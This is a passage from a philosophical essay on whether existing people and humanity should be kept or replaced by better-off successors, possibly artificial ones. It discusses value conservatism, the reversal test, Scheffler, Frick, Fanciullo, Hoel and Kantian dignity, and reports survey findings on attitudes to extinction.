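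The principle does not always favour the people who were there first. Suppose the replacing future has already happened, and the successors could bring back the original people only by dying themselves. Quigley argues that a good theory of conservatism should favour restoring what was recently lost, and that Nebel's theory does not clearly do so, because the newcomer also has status-value and the harm to the original is already done. This may be a defect when the theory is applied to colleges, but it seems the right result for people, since the successors would by then be existing people with lives to lose. Existing people have a claim because they are alive when someone makes the choice, so people who come later will have the same claim once they exist.

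### A consequentialist explanation

Quigley shows how people who want to bring about the best outcome might explain much of Cohen's evidence without adopting his view. We put time and attention into the things around us and grow attached to them, whether or not they are especially good. Losing them hurts, and that pain has to be weighed against the benefits of whatever replaces them. A museum that melts down its best-loved statue to make a slightly better one may leave its visitors worse off overall.

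Quigley draws on Cohen's third idea to answer the objection that we should train ourselves out of such attachments so that improvements would involve less loss. Someone who accepts nothing as given, and would leave a spouse as soon as a slightly better one appeared, is unlikely to live contentedly even if every exchange succeeds. A consequentialist therefore has reason to encourage people to hold on to what they have. Quigley's account also covers things that have never existed. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, it would be better to build her that house than a slightly finer one that means nothing to her.

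Attachment gives consequentialists a good explanation of why, in Cohen's examples, people should not trade in spouses and statues. It gives them much less reason to object to the replacing future, because everyone who was attached to the people replaced disappears at the same time. Nobody is left to grieve, and the successors will have attachments of their own. If only some people were replaced, the grief of the others would count, but the replacement is assumed to be complete and painless.

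### The reversal test

A critic may suspect that value conservatism merely expresses a common bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, review psychological evidence that people favour whatever they already have. In one experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% kept it when they could swap. In another study, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with very reliable service preferred their own combination, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable one that other customers had. About 58% of the customers who already had the less reliable service preferred to keep it.

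Bostrom and Ord's test is meant to detect this bias in moral arguments. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we should ask whether they think it would also be bad to decrease it. If they do, they must explain why the present amount is better than any nearby amount. Most possible amounts are not, so without an explanation we have reason to suspect bias. Their main example is intelligence. Critics who oppose a safe way of making everyone cleverer rarely want everyone to be less clever, so they need to explain why the current level is the right one.

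The people in the earlier example live at 10 units of well-being a year and could be replaced by successors at 12. A conservative says that this replacement would be bad. Replacing them with successors at 8 would obviously not be good either, so the critic asks why the current level of 10 should be special.

The conservative can answer that nothing is special about the current level of well-being. She would be delighted if the existing people could rise to 12 themselves. She objects to both proposals because everyone alive dies in both, however well the successors live. The test shows that she is not defending a level of well-being. It would be a problem for someone who also opposed raising existing people to 12, because that person would need to explain why.

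Bostrom and Ord anticipate this kind of answer. They list four ways to meet their challenge: the present amount may be well adapted by evolution, changing it may be too burdensome, the change may be too risky, or one may hold a person-affecting ethics on which creating better-off people is no improvement. They think none of these justifies opposing greater intelligence, partly because existing people would themselves benefit from being cleverer. But nobody alive benefits in the replacing future, so their rebuttal does not apply to it.

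They also have a stronger version, the Double Reversal Test. Imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and that a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset it. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone is about to become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would then add new poison to keep intelligence where it was. If so, it is hard to see why people should refuse the therapy when there is no poison. This is a strong argument for improving existing people, but it does not work for replacing them, because it depends on an intervention that cancels the natural change and leaves everyone as they were. No intervention does that for people who have died.

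Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, replies more generally that status quo bias is sometimes rational. He thinks Cohen's view expresses this bias, though Cohen did not think so. A change in either direction may destroy or damage something valuable that exists, and if Cohen is right, this is a reason to prefer the way things are. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of change may still be greater.

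He does not defend every preference for the status quo. If a genie offered to switch Britain to driving on the right without expense or disruption, the current practice of driving on the left would be no reason to refuse, since it has no value for its own sake. He contrasts this with the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. Job had reason to prefer that his first children had lived, however fine the later ones were.

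Nebel's reply shows that a conservative can pass the reversal test, but he admits that he offers no new argument for conservatism itself. People biased towards what they have will naturally like a principle that favours existing things, so the reply will not persuade anyone who already distrusts the principle. The story of Job is better evidence, because what happened to the children can explain the reaction. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) also contends that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet their challenge and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

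### A chain of replacements

If the reason to keep existing things can be outweighed, someone has to decide how much better a replacement must be. Suppose a town of 100 people lets a newcomer replace a resident only if the newcomer would be at least 20% better off. Each resident starts with 10 units of well-being a year, nobody ages, and one resident is replaced every year. The first newcomers have 12 units. Once everyone in the town has 12, newcomers with 14.4 become available, and the process repeats.

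| Years passed | Original residents left | Total well-being per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 99 | 1,002 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 6,192 |

Every replacement follows the rule, and the first one changes the total by only 0.2%. After a century none of the original residents are left, and after a thousand years the whole population has been replaced ten times. The rule protects current residents regardless of how long they have lived in the town, so each newcomer is protected only until someone 20% better off comes along.

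Nebel describes the same pattern in the preferences of a conservative, who prefers *x* to *y* while *x* exists but prefers *y* to *x* once *y* exists. These preferences are consistent because she never holds both at once. But since her preferences change with each replacement, she never prefers to return the town to its original state.

A stricter rule only slows the process. If the best possible life is 100 times as good as a present one, the 20% rule allows 25 complete turnovers. A rule that requires well-being to double allows six, but one is enough to remove all the original residents. Comparing each newcomer with the original residents instead of the latest ones would not prevent this, since the first round of newcomers passes that test too.

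The town could instead require that at least ninety of the original residents stay. That would stop the chain, but the other ten have the same claim as the ninety. To protect all of them, a conservative has to say that a better successor never justifies a person's death, or justifies it only in an emergency. Cohen's thesis does not imply this. The principle would have to come from what we owe to people, and it would not extend to statues.

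### Slow change without any deaths

A chain of replacements can also occur within a single life. In the keeping future nobody dies, but over a million years people might give up one memory, habit or belief after another for something better. Bostrom and Ord describe a series of this kind, in which disasters strike repeatedly. Each time, people take a therapy to offset the damage, and the damage later wears off. By the end everyone is far more intelligent than people are today, and it is hard to identify a step that anyone should have refused.

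Someone who applied existential conservatism to every valuable trait would have some reason to resist each of these steps, but also some reason not to let children grow up. Bostrom and Ord point out that children change profoundly without anyone thinking it bad for them, and suggest that adults could keep growing in the same way. They also accept that a sufficiently radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which might be bad for the original person.

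Nebel's version handles this better because it protects the person rather than each of her traits. She may exchange a trait whenever this is good for her, provided she still exists to benefit. That condition is easy to meet over a few decades, but over a million years the main question becomes whether she still exists. Neither Cohen nor Nebel offers a way to tell when slow improvement has become replacement.

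### Measuring from what already exists

In *Eigenism*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks tries to measure how much of a person or community survives a change. He treats identity as a pattern of information, which different beings can carry to different degrees. To judge an outcome, one multiplies each being's well-being (*w*) by its connectedness to the pattern (*c*), a number between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

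S = Σ *c* × *w*

Setting connectedness to 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else gives egoism, and setting it to 1 for every sentient being gives utilitarianism. Hendrycks wants something in between. He measures connectedness with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides credit for a joint result among its contributors. When the pieces of a pattern are independent, everyone who carries a piece gets an equal share of the credit for it, and one divides each person's total credit by the size of the whole pattern.

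In an invented village, the pattern has three pieces of equal size: a language that all four villagers speak, a recipe that Ana and Ben know, and a song that only Ana knows. Ana gets a quarter of the credit for the language, half for the recipe and all for the song. That adds up to 1.75 out of 3, so her connectedness is about 0.58. Ben's is 0.25, and the other two villagers have about 0.08 each, a seventh of Ana's.

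On Hendrycks's view, an individual is irreplaceable if she carries something that would disappear with her. He thinks individuals have the most moral weight for a community when they bring something of this kind to it. The weakness of this idea is that it makes people matter unequally. Suppose all four villagers have a well-being of 10. If Ana dies, the song is lost and the village's score falls from 10 to about 6.7. If a villager who knows only the language dies, the others take over that person's share of the credit and the score stays at 10. Real people all have private memories, so any actual death would lower the score. But the measure still values a person for what is unique in her pattern, whereas Nebel's principle requires only that she is worth caring about and would be better off alive.

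Hendrycks also argues that public officials should judge the future from the viewpoint of the existing social fabric. He considers whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels pleasure far more intensely than any human. Hendrycks thinks selling the parks would be a betrayal, because the mayor holds the city in trust for the community that lives there, and the machine has no part in its history. An impartial utilitarian might favor the sale.

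This standard rules out replacing a community with vast numbers of barely happy strangers because, however many there are, they only divide the credit for the generic part of the community's pattern, such as its language. But Hendrycks's proof assumes that the newcomers are worse off than the existing members. In the replacing future they are better off, and the formula sets no limit on how far a higher quality of life can raise their score, so the result depends on how much better off they are. Suppose that 30% of a community's pattern is generic and the other 70% would die with its members. Successors with a quality of life of 12 would score 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, well below the 10 of the people they replaced. Successors with a quality of life of 40 would score 12, which is higher than 10.

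The measure is less effective at ruling out gradual change. Hendrycks separates growth, in which a person gives up part of her pattern for a large enough gain, from self-betrayal, in which she gives up too much of it. But the formula sets no fixed limit on the loss. Suppose each step in a woman's development keeps 90% of her current pattern and raises her well-being by 20%. Each step then looks like an 8% improvement to the person who takes it, since 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08. If the best possible life is 100 times as good as the one she started with, she will take 25 such steps before the gains run out. If the losses compound, she will then have about 7% of her original pattern left. Yet under the formula, the result will still be almost seven times as good as staying as she was, from the viewpoint of the person she was at the start.

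## The case for keeping humanity rather than particular people

The town in the last section's example lost all hundred of its original residents within a century. Real towns do the same, because people die and children take their place, and hardly anyone thinks this ruins them. Some philosophers similarly think the human line should last, along with its practices and unfinished projects, while individuals are born and die as they always have. Someone who believes this can accept the individuals claim, since humanity consists of people, but has no particular reason to accept the survival claim.

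Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think the deaths of billions are only part of what would make extinction terrible. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young, but the difference seems to be that others will outlive them.

### A world with no children

Samuel Scheffler explores this difference with a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone on Earth has become infertile but can still live out a normal lifespan. Scheffler expects that people in this world would lose heart. A scientist decades away from a cure for cancer, for example, would see little point in continuing the research. He thinks people might also lose interest in activities with no obvious aim in the future, such as reading novels or listening to music.

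Scheffler thinks that if people became infertile and humanity were going to die out, many things would "come to matter to us less" (quoted in Cholbi 2015, *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*). He calls this the *afterlife conjecture*, where the "afterlife" is other people's lives after one's own death. Everyone alive now will be dead in little more than a century, and we carry on knowing it. Universal infertility would shorten nobody's life, yet Scheffler thinks it would devastate us. He therefore thinks that humanity's survival matters more to us, in some ways, than our own.

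This contrast is weaker evidence about a civilization that has conquered ageing. People have always had to accept death, so their calm about it may be resignation. Someone who lives for a million years can also finish her own research instead of leaving it to strangers. Scheffler would doubt that she could value things as we do, because he thinks valuing depends on having limited time. But she would still have to choose which friend to spend this evening with. She also could not live forever, because the stars will eventually go out, as Handfield notes in *A good exit*.

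Scheffler argues that our distress about extinction shows that we care about more than experiences, since most of us will not be there when it happens. Cholbi replies that we may be dreading the experiences of the last generation, who would grieve, watch their projects fail and have to think constantly about their own deaths. This explains some of the distress, but if a drug kept the last people cheerful to the end, many of us would presumably still think something terrible had happened. A defender of the total view could say this is because of the happy lives that never began.

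Handfield accepts that the last generation would suffer a serious loss, and cites the philosopher James Lenman, who compares it to the loss of people who planned to have children and find that they can't. The loss is greatest for those who live near the end. For example, if people gave up philosophy shortly after a philosopher's death, this would damage her work far more than Plato's. Some generation has to be the last, so postponing extinction only moves the loss to other people, though each generation that could be the last has a reason to postpone it. In the replacing future, the last humans might escape most of this loss if their successors carried on what they had started.

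### Scheffler's four reasons

In lectures at Oxford in 2015, Scheffler set out four kinds of reason to care about future generations:

- *Love*: we love humanity and want it to survive and do well.
- *Interest*: we want our own lives to be worthwhile, and much of what we do would be less worthwhile if nobody came after us.
- *Value*: to value music or science is partly to want it to last, which it can do only if there are people to keep it going.
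- *Reciprocity*: future people depend on us for their existence and living conditions, and we depend on them for much of the point of what we do.

None of these reasons requires a theory that ranks populations by their well-being. Scheffler thinks such theories misdescribe our concern, which is for the chain of generations to continue in conditions where people can flourish. All four reasons start from attachments people already have, so he thinks our concern for the future comes from a conservative disposition.

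The philosopher Hilary Greaves finds one reading of Scheffler's reasons of interest "somewhat grotesque". If the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake, it seems wrong to give much weight to feeling better about one's own life while hanging out the laundry. This would be a strong objection if self-interest were his only reason, but he offers three others. Greaves also objects that he describes what already matters to us without showing that it should. This second objection is more serious over long periods, because his reasons, like his attitudinal conservatism, would have much less force for a civilization that had stopped caring.

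### Frick on humanity's final value

Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, and that the right response is to try to sustain humanity into the future. In his view, this reason would remain even if people stopped caring. In a passage quoted in Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, he bases this value on humanity's capacities for language, rational thought and morality, its art and science, and its sense of history.

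Frick's view differs from the total view on whether it matters how long humanity lasts. Suppose a trillion happy people could either live all at once, after which humanity dies out, or live over ten thousand years at ten billion a century. If their lives are equally good either way, the total view ranks the two histories equally. Frick can prefer the longer one, because people can cherish a thing and want it to last without wanting more of it.

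Finneron-Burns points out that we can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees grow. Frick's view must therefore give us some reason to create people, though not as many as possible. Nebel's conservatism can't provide such a reason. But Finneron-Burns's argument depends on people dying. If people lived as long as humanity could, we could preserve humanity without creating anyone new.

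It is also unclear what has to survive. Frick imagines human generations that each start from scratch, knowing nothing of those before them. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is gone. Finneron-Burns adds the case of a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, ending complex language, art and science. If humanity has ended in that case, it must be more than a biological species. She observes that if humanity consists of what humans can do, it could even continue without any humans.

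### Fanciullo's objection

James Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects that any extra value of this kind will conflict with the welfare of future people. He compares humanity dying out gently, with nobody dying early, with futures where people keep having children indefinitely. If all those future lives would be miserable, extinction is better, and he expects Frick and Scheffler to agree, even if every life would be just barely not worth living. If every life would be barely worth living, extinction is worse.

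Fanciullo then imagines turning the slightly bad future into the slightly good one by improving one life at a time. On the total view, continuing becomes better than extinction as soon as the good lives outweigh the bad ones. Those who believe in humanity's extra value have to say at what point they think continuing becomes better. If it is almost the same point, Fanciullo says, the extra value is no more than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad life.

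If humanity's value can instead make up for some net suffering, someone has to specify how much. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, each good life counts for 1, each bad life for −1, and humanity itself for 100. Continuing is then better than extinction with up to 549 bad lives. If humanity counts for 200, the limit is 599. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between such numbers. He considers the reply that futures near the middle are only roughly comparable with extinction, just as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. But extinction would still become definitely better at some point, and he thinks any choice of that point would also be arbitrary.

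This difficulty is real, but it also arises for other values. People who value both their city's cathedral and its hospital have no formula for how many hospital beds a new cathedral roof is worth, and nobody concludes that the cathedral is worthless. People who hold the total view face a similar problem, because they must weigh years of depression against a happy marriage before they can call a life barely worth living. Fanciullo himself grants that he has not shown the extra value to be unreal, and that we may just be unable to tell how much it matters.

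Fanciullo's claim that humanity's value might be tiny is less convincing. The value could be large but depend on people's lives going well on the whole, just as a friendship's value may depend on the friends not making each other miserable. Such a value would rarely determine whether extinction was better, the only comparison he tests, but it could still determine which of two good futures was better, one with humans or one without. The drawback is that a single life could tip the balance and eliminate a great deal of value, unless the value faded gradually as lives got worse.

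In a good far future everyone's life is well worth living, so the choice is between keeping humanity and replacing it with even happier successors. In the earlier example, humanity's extra value would have to exceed the replacing future's lead of 2 × 10^16 units over a million years. Unless that extra value grew as humanity lasted, the lead would eventually exceed it, just as it would exceed a fixed penalty for death. The lack of a specified weight for humanity's value is therefore a bigger problem here than in Fanciullo's own cases.

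### Partiality toward one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not have her family killed or sterilized so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She does not claim that humanity is worth more than its successors, and she grants that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify.

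She accepts very gradual improvement if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. To explain how this differs from replacement, she imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. Over time the llamas become very clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be admirable, but the chimpanzees have lost the future they would have kept if their own descendants had slowly become human. She also values every creature along the way, and says her children matter to her whether or not they have children of their own.

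Critics reply that a preference can be hardwired without being good. People also have an innate urge to hurt those who oppose them, and most try to suppress it. The comparison is a little unfair, because people's love of their families rarely interferes with their other aims as vengefulness does. But a preference for humans could interfere with other aims if it left no room for happy minds of other kinds. Panickssery therefore needs to endorse her preference on reflection, which she may well do.

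Another reply is that people can love those who aren't descended from them. Adoptive parents love their children, and people might come to love artificial minds as they love their grandchildren. If so, partiality would give them a reason to welcome these minds, at least alongside humans. Panickssery could answer that she still wouldn't give up the grandchildren she has.

Panickssery's family example is persuasive, but it is better evidence for keeping particular people than for her conclusion that we should keep the species. She would refuse to exchange her sister for a kinder woman, even though both are human. This kind of partiality also gives each person a different reason. Panickssery doesn't expect anyone else to prefer her family to their own, and relies on most people wanting descendants. This may justify humanity in refusing to step aside, but it does not show that the future would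 be worse if humanity agreed to do so.

### Hoel's case for a human future

In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the stronger claim that being human is itself a moral good. He cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugs keep everyone happy but people lack human relationships and ways of living. He also describes the plaster casts of the dead at Pompeii, who hold hands and shelter their children. He thinks their deaths move us because we recognize that their lives were like ours.

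Hoel admits that "human" is a subjective term, so he proposes a "Shakespeare Test". It asks whether a future civilization still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work, and whether it could still appreciate the plays. He describes three futures that he thinks would fail:

- Parents select their children's genes for intelligence, looks and competitiveness, at the expense of empathy, and the children come to despise ordinary people.
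- Intelligent machines take over but have no conscious experience, so any praise they offer Shakespeare means nothing.
- People connect their brains until they form a single mind, which Hoel says might look more like "the murder of billions".

The test has an advantage over a biological definition because it is based on love, rivalry and family life instead of DNA. It therefore doesn't exclude all artificial successors. Hoel objects to machines that may be unconscious, but conscious ones with friends, enemies and children could pass. His objection to the single mind also supports the individuals claim, since a civilization without individuals who quarrel or fall in love would have little reason to value *Othello*.

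His other argument is weaker. He says human ethics doesn't apply to a sufficiently strange civilization, any more than it applies to lions. But if we can't judge such civilizations at all, we can't call them horrors either. He could conclude at most that we don't know whether they would be good, and a civilization with ages to learn about them might find out.

### What people think

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people care more about the deaths in an extinction or about the loss of humanity's future. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the greater loss was the step from no catastrophe to 80%, which involves four times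 as many deaths, or the step from 80% to 100%, which ends humanity.

Different participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a "utopia" version, humanity would have a very long and much happier future unless everyone died. The table gives the percentage who thought the step to 100% was worse.

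| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people. The last group came from the effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, and its members had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

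The sterility version, which involves no deaths, comes closest to Scheffler's scenario. Most participants still thought the step to 80% was worse than the step to 100%. In Britain, the share who chose the step to 100% was about twice as high as in the basic version, but in the United States the difference was not statistically significant. This supports Scheffler less than he might have hoped, though he never claimed that the end of humanity is worse than mass infertility by any particular margin.

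The utopia result is harder to interpret. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people care about how good the lost future would have been. But participants in this version, unlike those in the basic one, also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been responding to the loss of what humanity had built rather than the loss of happier lives.

More recent surveys somewhat support this possibility. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct within a century. In the US, 69% of one sample of 185 people and 66% of another of 251 called it bad, as did 70% of 143 people in China. Between 6% and 9% of each sample called it good, and the rest said neither. Participants most strongly endorsed three reasons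 for thinking it bad: losing all human progress, failing in a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, they thought even a painless extinction would be bad.

These surveys asked about extinction without mentioning what might succeed humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Someone who makes that prediction might regard the outcome as a disaster or as progress. None of these surveys asked people to judge a future in which conscious artificial minds took over and lived well.

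Findings like these bear most directly on Scheffler's argument, because it starts from what people care about. They can show that concern for humanity is common outside philosophy, but not that humanity has the final value Frick claims for it, since most people can be wrong about what is valuable. The answers were also unstable. A brief reminder about the long term raised the British figure from 23% to 50%, which suggests that many participants had not thought about the question before. Schubert and colleagues caution that the answers may not be people's considered views.

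### When good successors follow

Suppose everyone alive now dies painlessly and beings with good lives replace them. On the views in this section, whether there is any further loss depends on who the successors are. They could be ordinary children raised by people alive now, conscious artificial minds who grew up with human art, science and history, or happy strangers who know nothing about humanity.

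| View | Ordinary children | Artificial heirs | Happy strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheffler | No further loss | Little, if they carry on what we value | Great loss |
| Frick | No further loss | Depends on whether they count as humanity | Great loss |
| Panickssery | No further loss | Loss of her own kind | Loss of her own kind |
| Hoel | No further loss | Perhaps none, if they pass his test | Great loss, if Shakespeare means nothing to them |

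On most of these views, though not the total view, the end of human history would be a loss even if the strangers' lives were wonderful. Those views therefore reflect more than a concern for well-being. The views differ about the artificial heirs because descent matters to Panickssery, while the other views depend at least partly on what the heirs do, think or feel.

If ordinary children replace the people who die, none of these views implies any loss beyond the deaths. That is unsurprising, since humanity has always survived this way. But people in the past could not have lived for ages, whereas people in a good far future could. If a woman in that future would rather live another thousand years than die to make room for a child, the survival of humanity gives her no reason to die, because humanity would survive either way. For the same reason, it gives nobody else a reason to keep her alive.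 Scheffler and Frick can agree that her death would be bad for her, but to explain why others should prevent it, they would need a reason that concerns her in particular.

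## The case from what is owed to each person

A woman who wants to live another thousand years needs a reason that is about her, not the species. Immanuel Kant offered one in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he distinguished two kinds of value. A thing has a *price* if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and a *dignity* if nothing can. A banknote and a train seat each have a price, because another of the same kind will do just as well. Kant thought people have dignity because of their rational nature, their capacity to act for reasons.

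On this view, it is a mistake to look for someone good enough to replace an existing person. Cohen's conservative gives the old statue extra weight, but a good enough new statue can still outweigh it. Kant doesn't weigh people against each other at all. His principle could therefore stop the chain of replacements in the town of a hundred residents, which the 20% rule only slowed, without also protecting statues and colleges.

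### Why a better person is not an equivalent

We often compare people by how well they play the piano, how happy they are, or how kind they are to their neighbours. If none of these comparisons measures what a person is worth, Kant's followers need to explain why.

The philosopher J. David Velleman (2015), in *Beyond Price*, looks for the explanation in love. Parents treasure their child as special and irreplaceable, and also believe that every other child deserves the same from someone. Velleman argues that everyone can be special, even though this seems to make nobody special, because being special does not mean outranking others. A person's value calls for attending to that person alone and refusing to think about alternatives. Everyone can deserve this response, whereas only one runner can deserve the gold medal.

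He thinks that love begins when we vividly perceive that someone has an inner life as real as our own. A woman's crooked smile may make her husband notice this. But the smile is only a sign of her value, and she would be worth just as much with a straight one. So it would be no use telling him about another woman with an even more charming smile.

Similarly, the planners of the replacing future may be able to show that the successors will be happier and wiser than existing people. But if Velleman is right, comparing people's qualities doesn't show whether one person can substitute for another.

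Velleman holds that love and respect are responses to the same value in a person. Love lowers our emotional defences against her and tends to involve us in her life. Respect restrains our tendency to use her for our own purposes, and mostly means leaving her free to pursue hers. We can respect people we have never met, so respect can extend to ten billion strangers even though nobody can love them all.

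Niko Kolodny instead thinks our reason for loving someone lies in our relationship with them. Velleman objects that this makes love self-centred, because it responds to what people are to us and not to what they are in themselves. Such reasons also would not protect a hermit whom nobody knows, though Kolodny accepts that people matter in themselves as well. Philosophers have not settled why a loved person is irreplaceable. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* argues that three prominent explanations all fall short, and proposes another based on desire.

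### Choosing without comparing

In *Incomparable Numbers*, Kenneth Walden argues that the value of persons is incomparable. Refusing to compare people is harder when someone has to choose between them. Walden imagines a monster on its way to an island where one person is in one house and two are in another. Helen can save the people in only one house. If two people are not worth more than one, she seems to lack the obvious reason for saving the two.

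Kieran Setiya accepts something close to this. In *Love and the Value of a Life* (2014), he argues that a person's humanity is reason enough to love them, whatever their qualities and whether or not one knows them. According to Errol Lord's *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses*, Velleman sees love as a way of appreciating someone's value that does not itself involve favouring anyone, whereas Setiya thinks it essentially includes a disposition to favour the person one loves. If a man may save his drowning wife instead of several strangers, and her humanity is enough to justify him, then a passer-by who has never met her may do the same. By this reasoning, Helen may save the one.

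Setiya does not claim that she must, and he leaves open that it would sometimes be wrong not to save the two, because they are the greater number. His view implies that, in the replacing future, people could reasonably refuse to trade their contemporaries for a better population, but it does not give those contemporaries a right to that refusal.

However, the replacing future is an easier case than Helen's. Both of her houses contain people who will die without help, whereas nobody dies if the successors are never created. If existing people want to live, killing them violates their autonomy, even if the successors would be happier. Unlike a fixed penalty for death, a prohibition on killing is as strong after a billion years as after one.

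But the prohibition covers less than the survival claim. A civilization might kill nobody but withdraw the treatments that keep its oldest members alive and spend the money on newcomers. Velleman allows that respect can also rule out indifference to whether people have the means to pursue their aims, which would count against withdrawing the treatments, but he does not say how much anyone must spend on such treatments.

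Lord raises a difficulty about people who change, using the example of a couple, Italo and Ifrah. When they are young, each loves the other for particular qualities, such as Ifrah's wit and her love of whisky and Rilke. By old age, Italo has become secretive, irritable and reckless. If his earlier qualities justified Ifrah's love, she now has no justification for it, and Lord finds it monstrous to think she would be forbidden to go on loving him. But if the only justification for love is that someone is a person, Italo had no more reason to love the young Ifrah than to love her rival.

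Lord solves this by treating dignity like a colour. Just as everything red is a particular shade of red, everyone who has dignity has it in a particular way. Ifrah's wit is part of how she has dignity, so it gives Italo a reason to love her in particular. Italo still has dignity in old age, but he has it in a different way.

People in the keeping future would change far more than Italo, but on Lord's view they would still be worthy of love, and others would still have a duty to respect them as long as they remained the same people. Lord's account also lets qualities matter without making people exchangeable, since a wittier successor to Ifrah would have dignity in her own way but would not have Ifrah's dignity.

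### Respect does not require more people

Kant called a person a "self-existent end". Velleman explains that we value such an end as something that already exists, not as a result to bring about. For example, a man who tends his late grandfather's roses for his grandfather's sake is acting out of regard for him, not trying to bring him into existence. Likewise, we respect people by treating existing people in certain ways, and we don't respect people any better by creating more of them.

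So the argument from dignity supports the survival claim, at least to the extent of ruling out killing, but not the individuals claim. In the keeping future, existing people could welcome ten billion newcomers or none without disrespecting anyone. Any newcomers have dignity too, so the original people may not remove them to get more space.

Artificial newcomers would also have dignity if they had rational natures, but it might be hard to tell whether they did. Velleman is quite sure that he loved his late poodle because he seemed to see someone in its eyes, though in clear-headed moments he does not believe that anyone was there. People could make the same mistake about a machine, or fail to see someone in a machine because it was too unlike them.

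Respecting people means leaving them free to change their own lives. Velleman writes that he came to care about lacrosse, Morris dancing, poetry slams and photography because his sons had chosen them. On his account, a person's good is the full use of her capacity to direct her own life. Someone in the keeping future who gives up music for mathematics, or redesigns her own memory, is using that capacity. In the converging future, the process continues even if she wants it to stop, which is a reason to object on her behalf no matter how good the final values are.

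### If everyone freely chose to die out

Suppose that after a hundred thousand years, everyone alive decides they have had enough. They have no more children, and each ends their life at a time they choose. Nobody deceives or threatens them. We might expect a defender of dignity not to object, since respecting people largely means not interfering with them.

Velleman does object to at least many of the individual choices. Someone who ends her life to escape unhappiness assumes that her happiness is worth caring about, but Velleman thinks it is worth caring about only because she herself is. He therefore considers it irrational for her to destroy herself for the sake of her happiness, just as it would be irrational to sacrifice happiness for money when money is worth having only for the happiness it brings. He thinks hastening death becomes appropriate only when deterioration or suffering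 has compromised a person's autonomy.

This argument seems weaker for people who have already lived for a very long time. Velleman grants that suicide may exercise autonomy as well as violate it, so he rests his case on self-love rather than respect. He thinks self-love makes us want to use our capacities fully, in many pursuits and not in one final choice. This gives a person reason to stay alive while she still has aims to pursue. If she has achieved everything she cared about and has searched for something new without success, it is less clear what she would lose by dying. Velleman could reply that she might still find a new aim. Even if he is right and she chooses badly, it doesn't follow that anyone may stop her.

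Velleman also worries about whether the choice would be free. He draws on Thomas Schelling and Gerald Dworkin, who showed that having an option can harm people even if they never use it. A night cashier, for instance, is safer if he can't open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. Similarly, once someone offers a patient help in dying, the patient can no longer go on living without having chosen to, and he may feel he has to justify that choice. Velleman believes some people are entitled to help in dying, but argues that a general right to it would harm many others in this way.

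The same pressure could arise over successors. A civilization might design wonderful successors and ask for volunteers to make room for them. Everyone who stayed would then visibly be keeping a happier being from existing. As more people left, staying would become more embarrassing, and the last few might go out of shame. Everyone would have formally agreed to the replacing future, but Velleman's argument gives good reason to doubt that they all agreed freely. A civilization could reduce the pressure by never making a newcomer's arrival depend on someone else's departure.

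If people die out with no successors in view and no pressure to do so, nobody has wronged anyone. Many of us would still think it a great loss that no people were left. The argument from dignity can't explain why, because it concerns how to treat people, and everyone has been treated as they were due.

### Who can lose

Another case for keeping existing people doesn't depend on dignity. Like Nebel's principle, it starts from the fact that existing people can lose something and merely possible people cannot. In the earlier example, each existing person loses ten million units if they are replaced, but if nobody creates the successors, no one misses out on a life at 12 units a year. Only replacement causes anyone a loss, so person-affecting reasons favour the keeping future.

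The result would be the same if the successors had 12,000 units a year. This makes the argument very strong, but hard to believe as a complete account of what matters.

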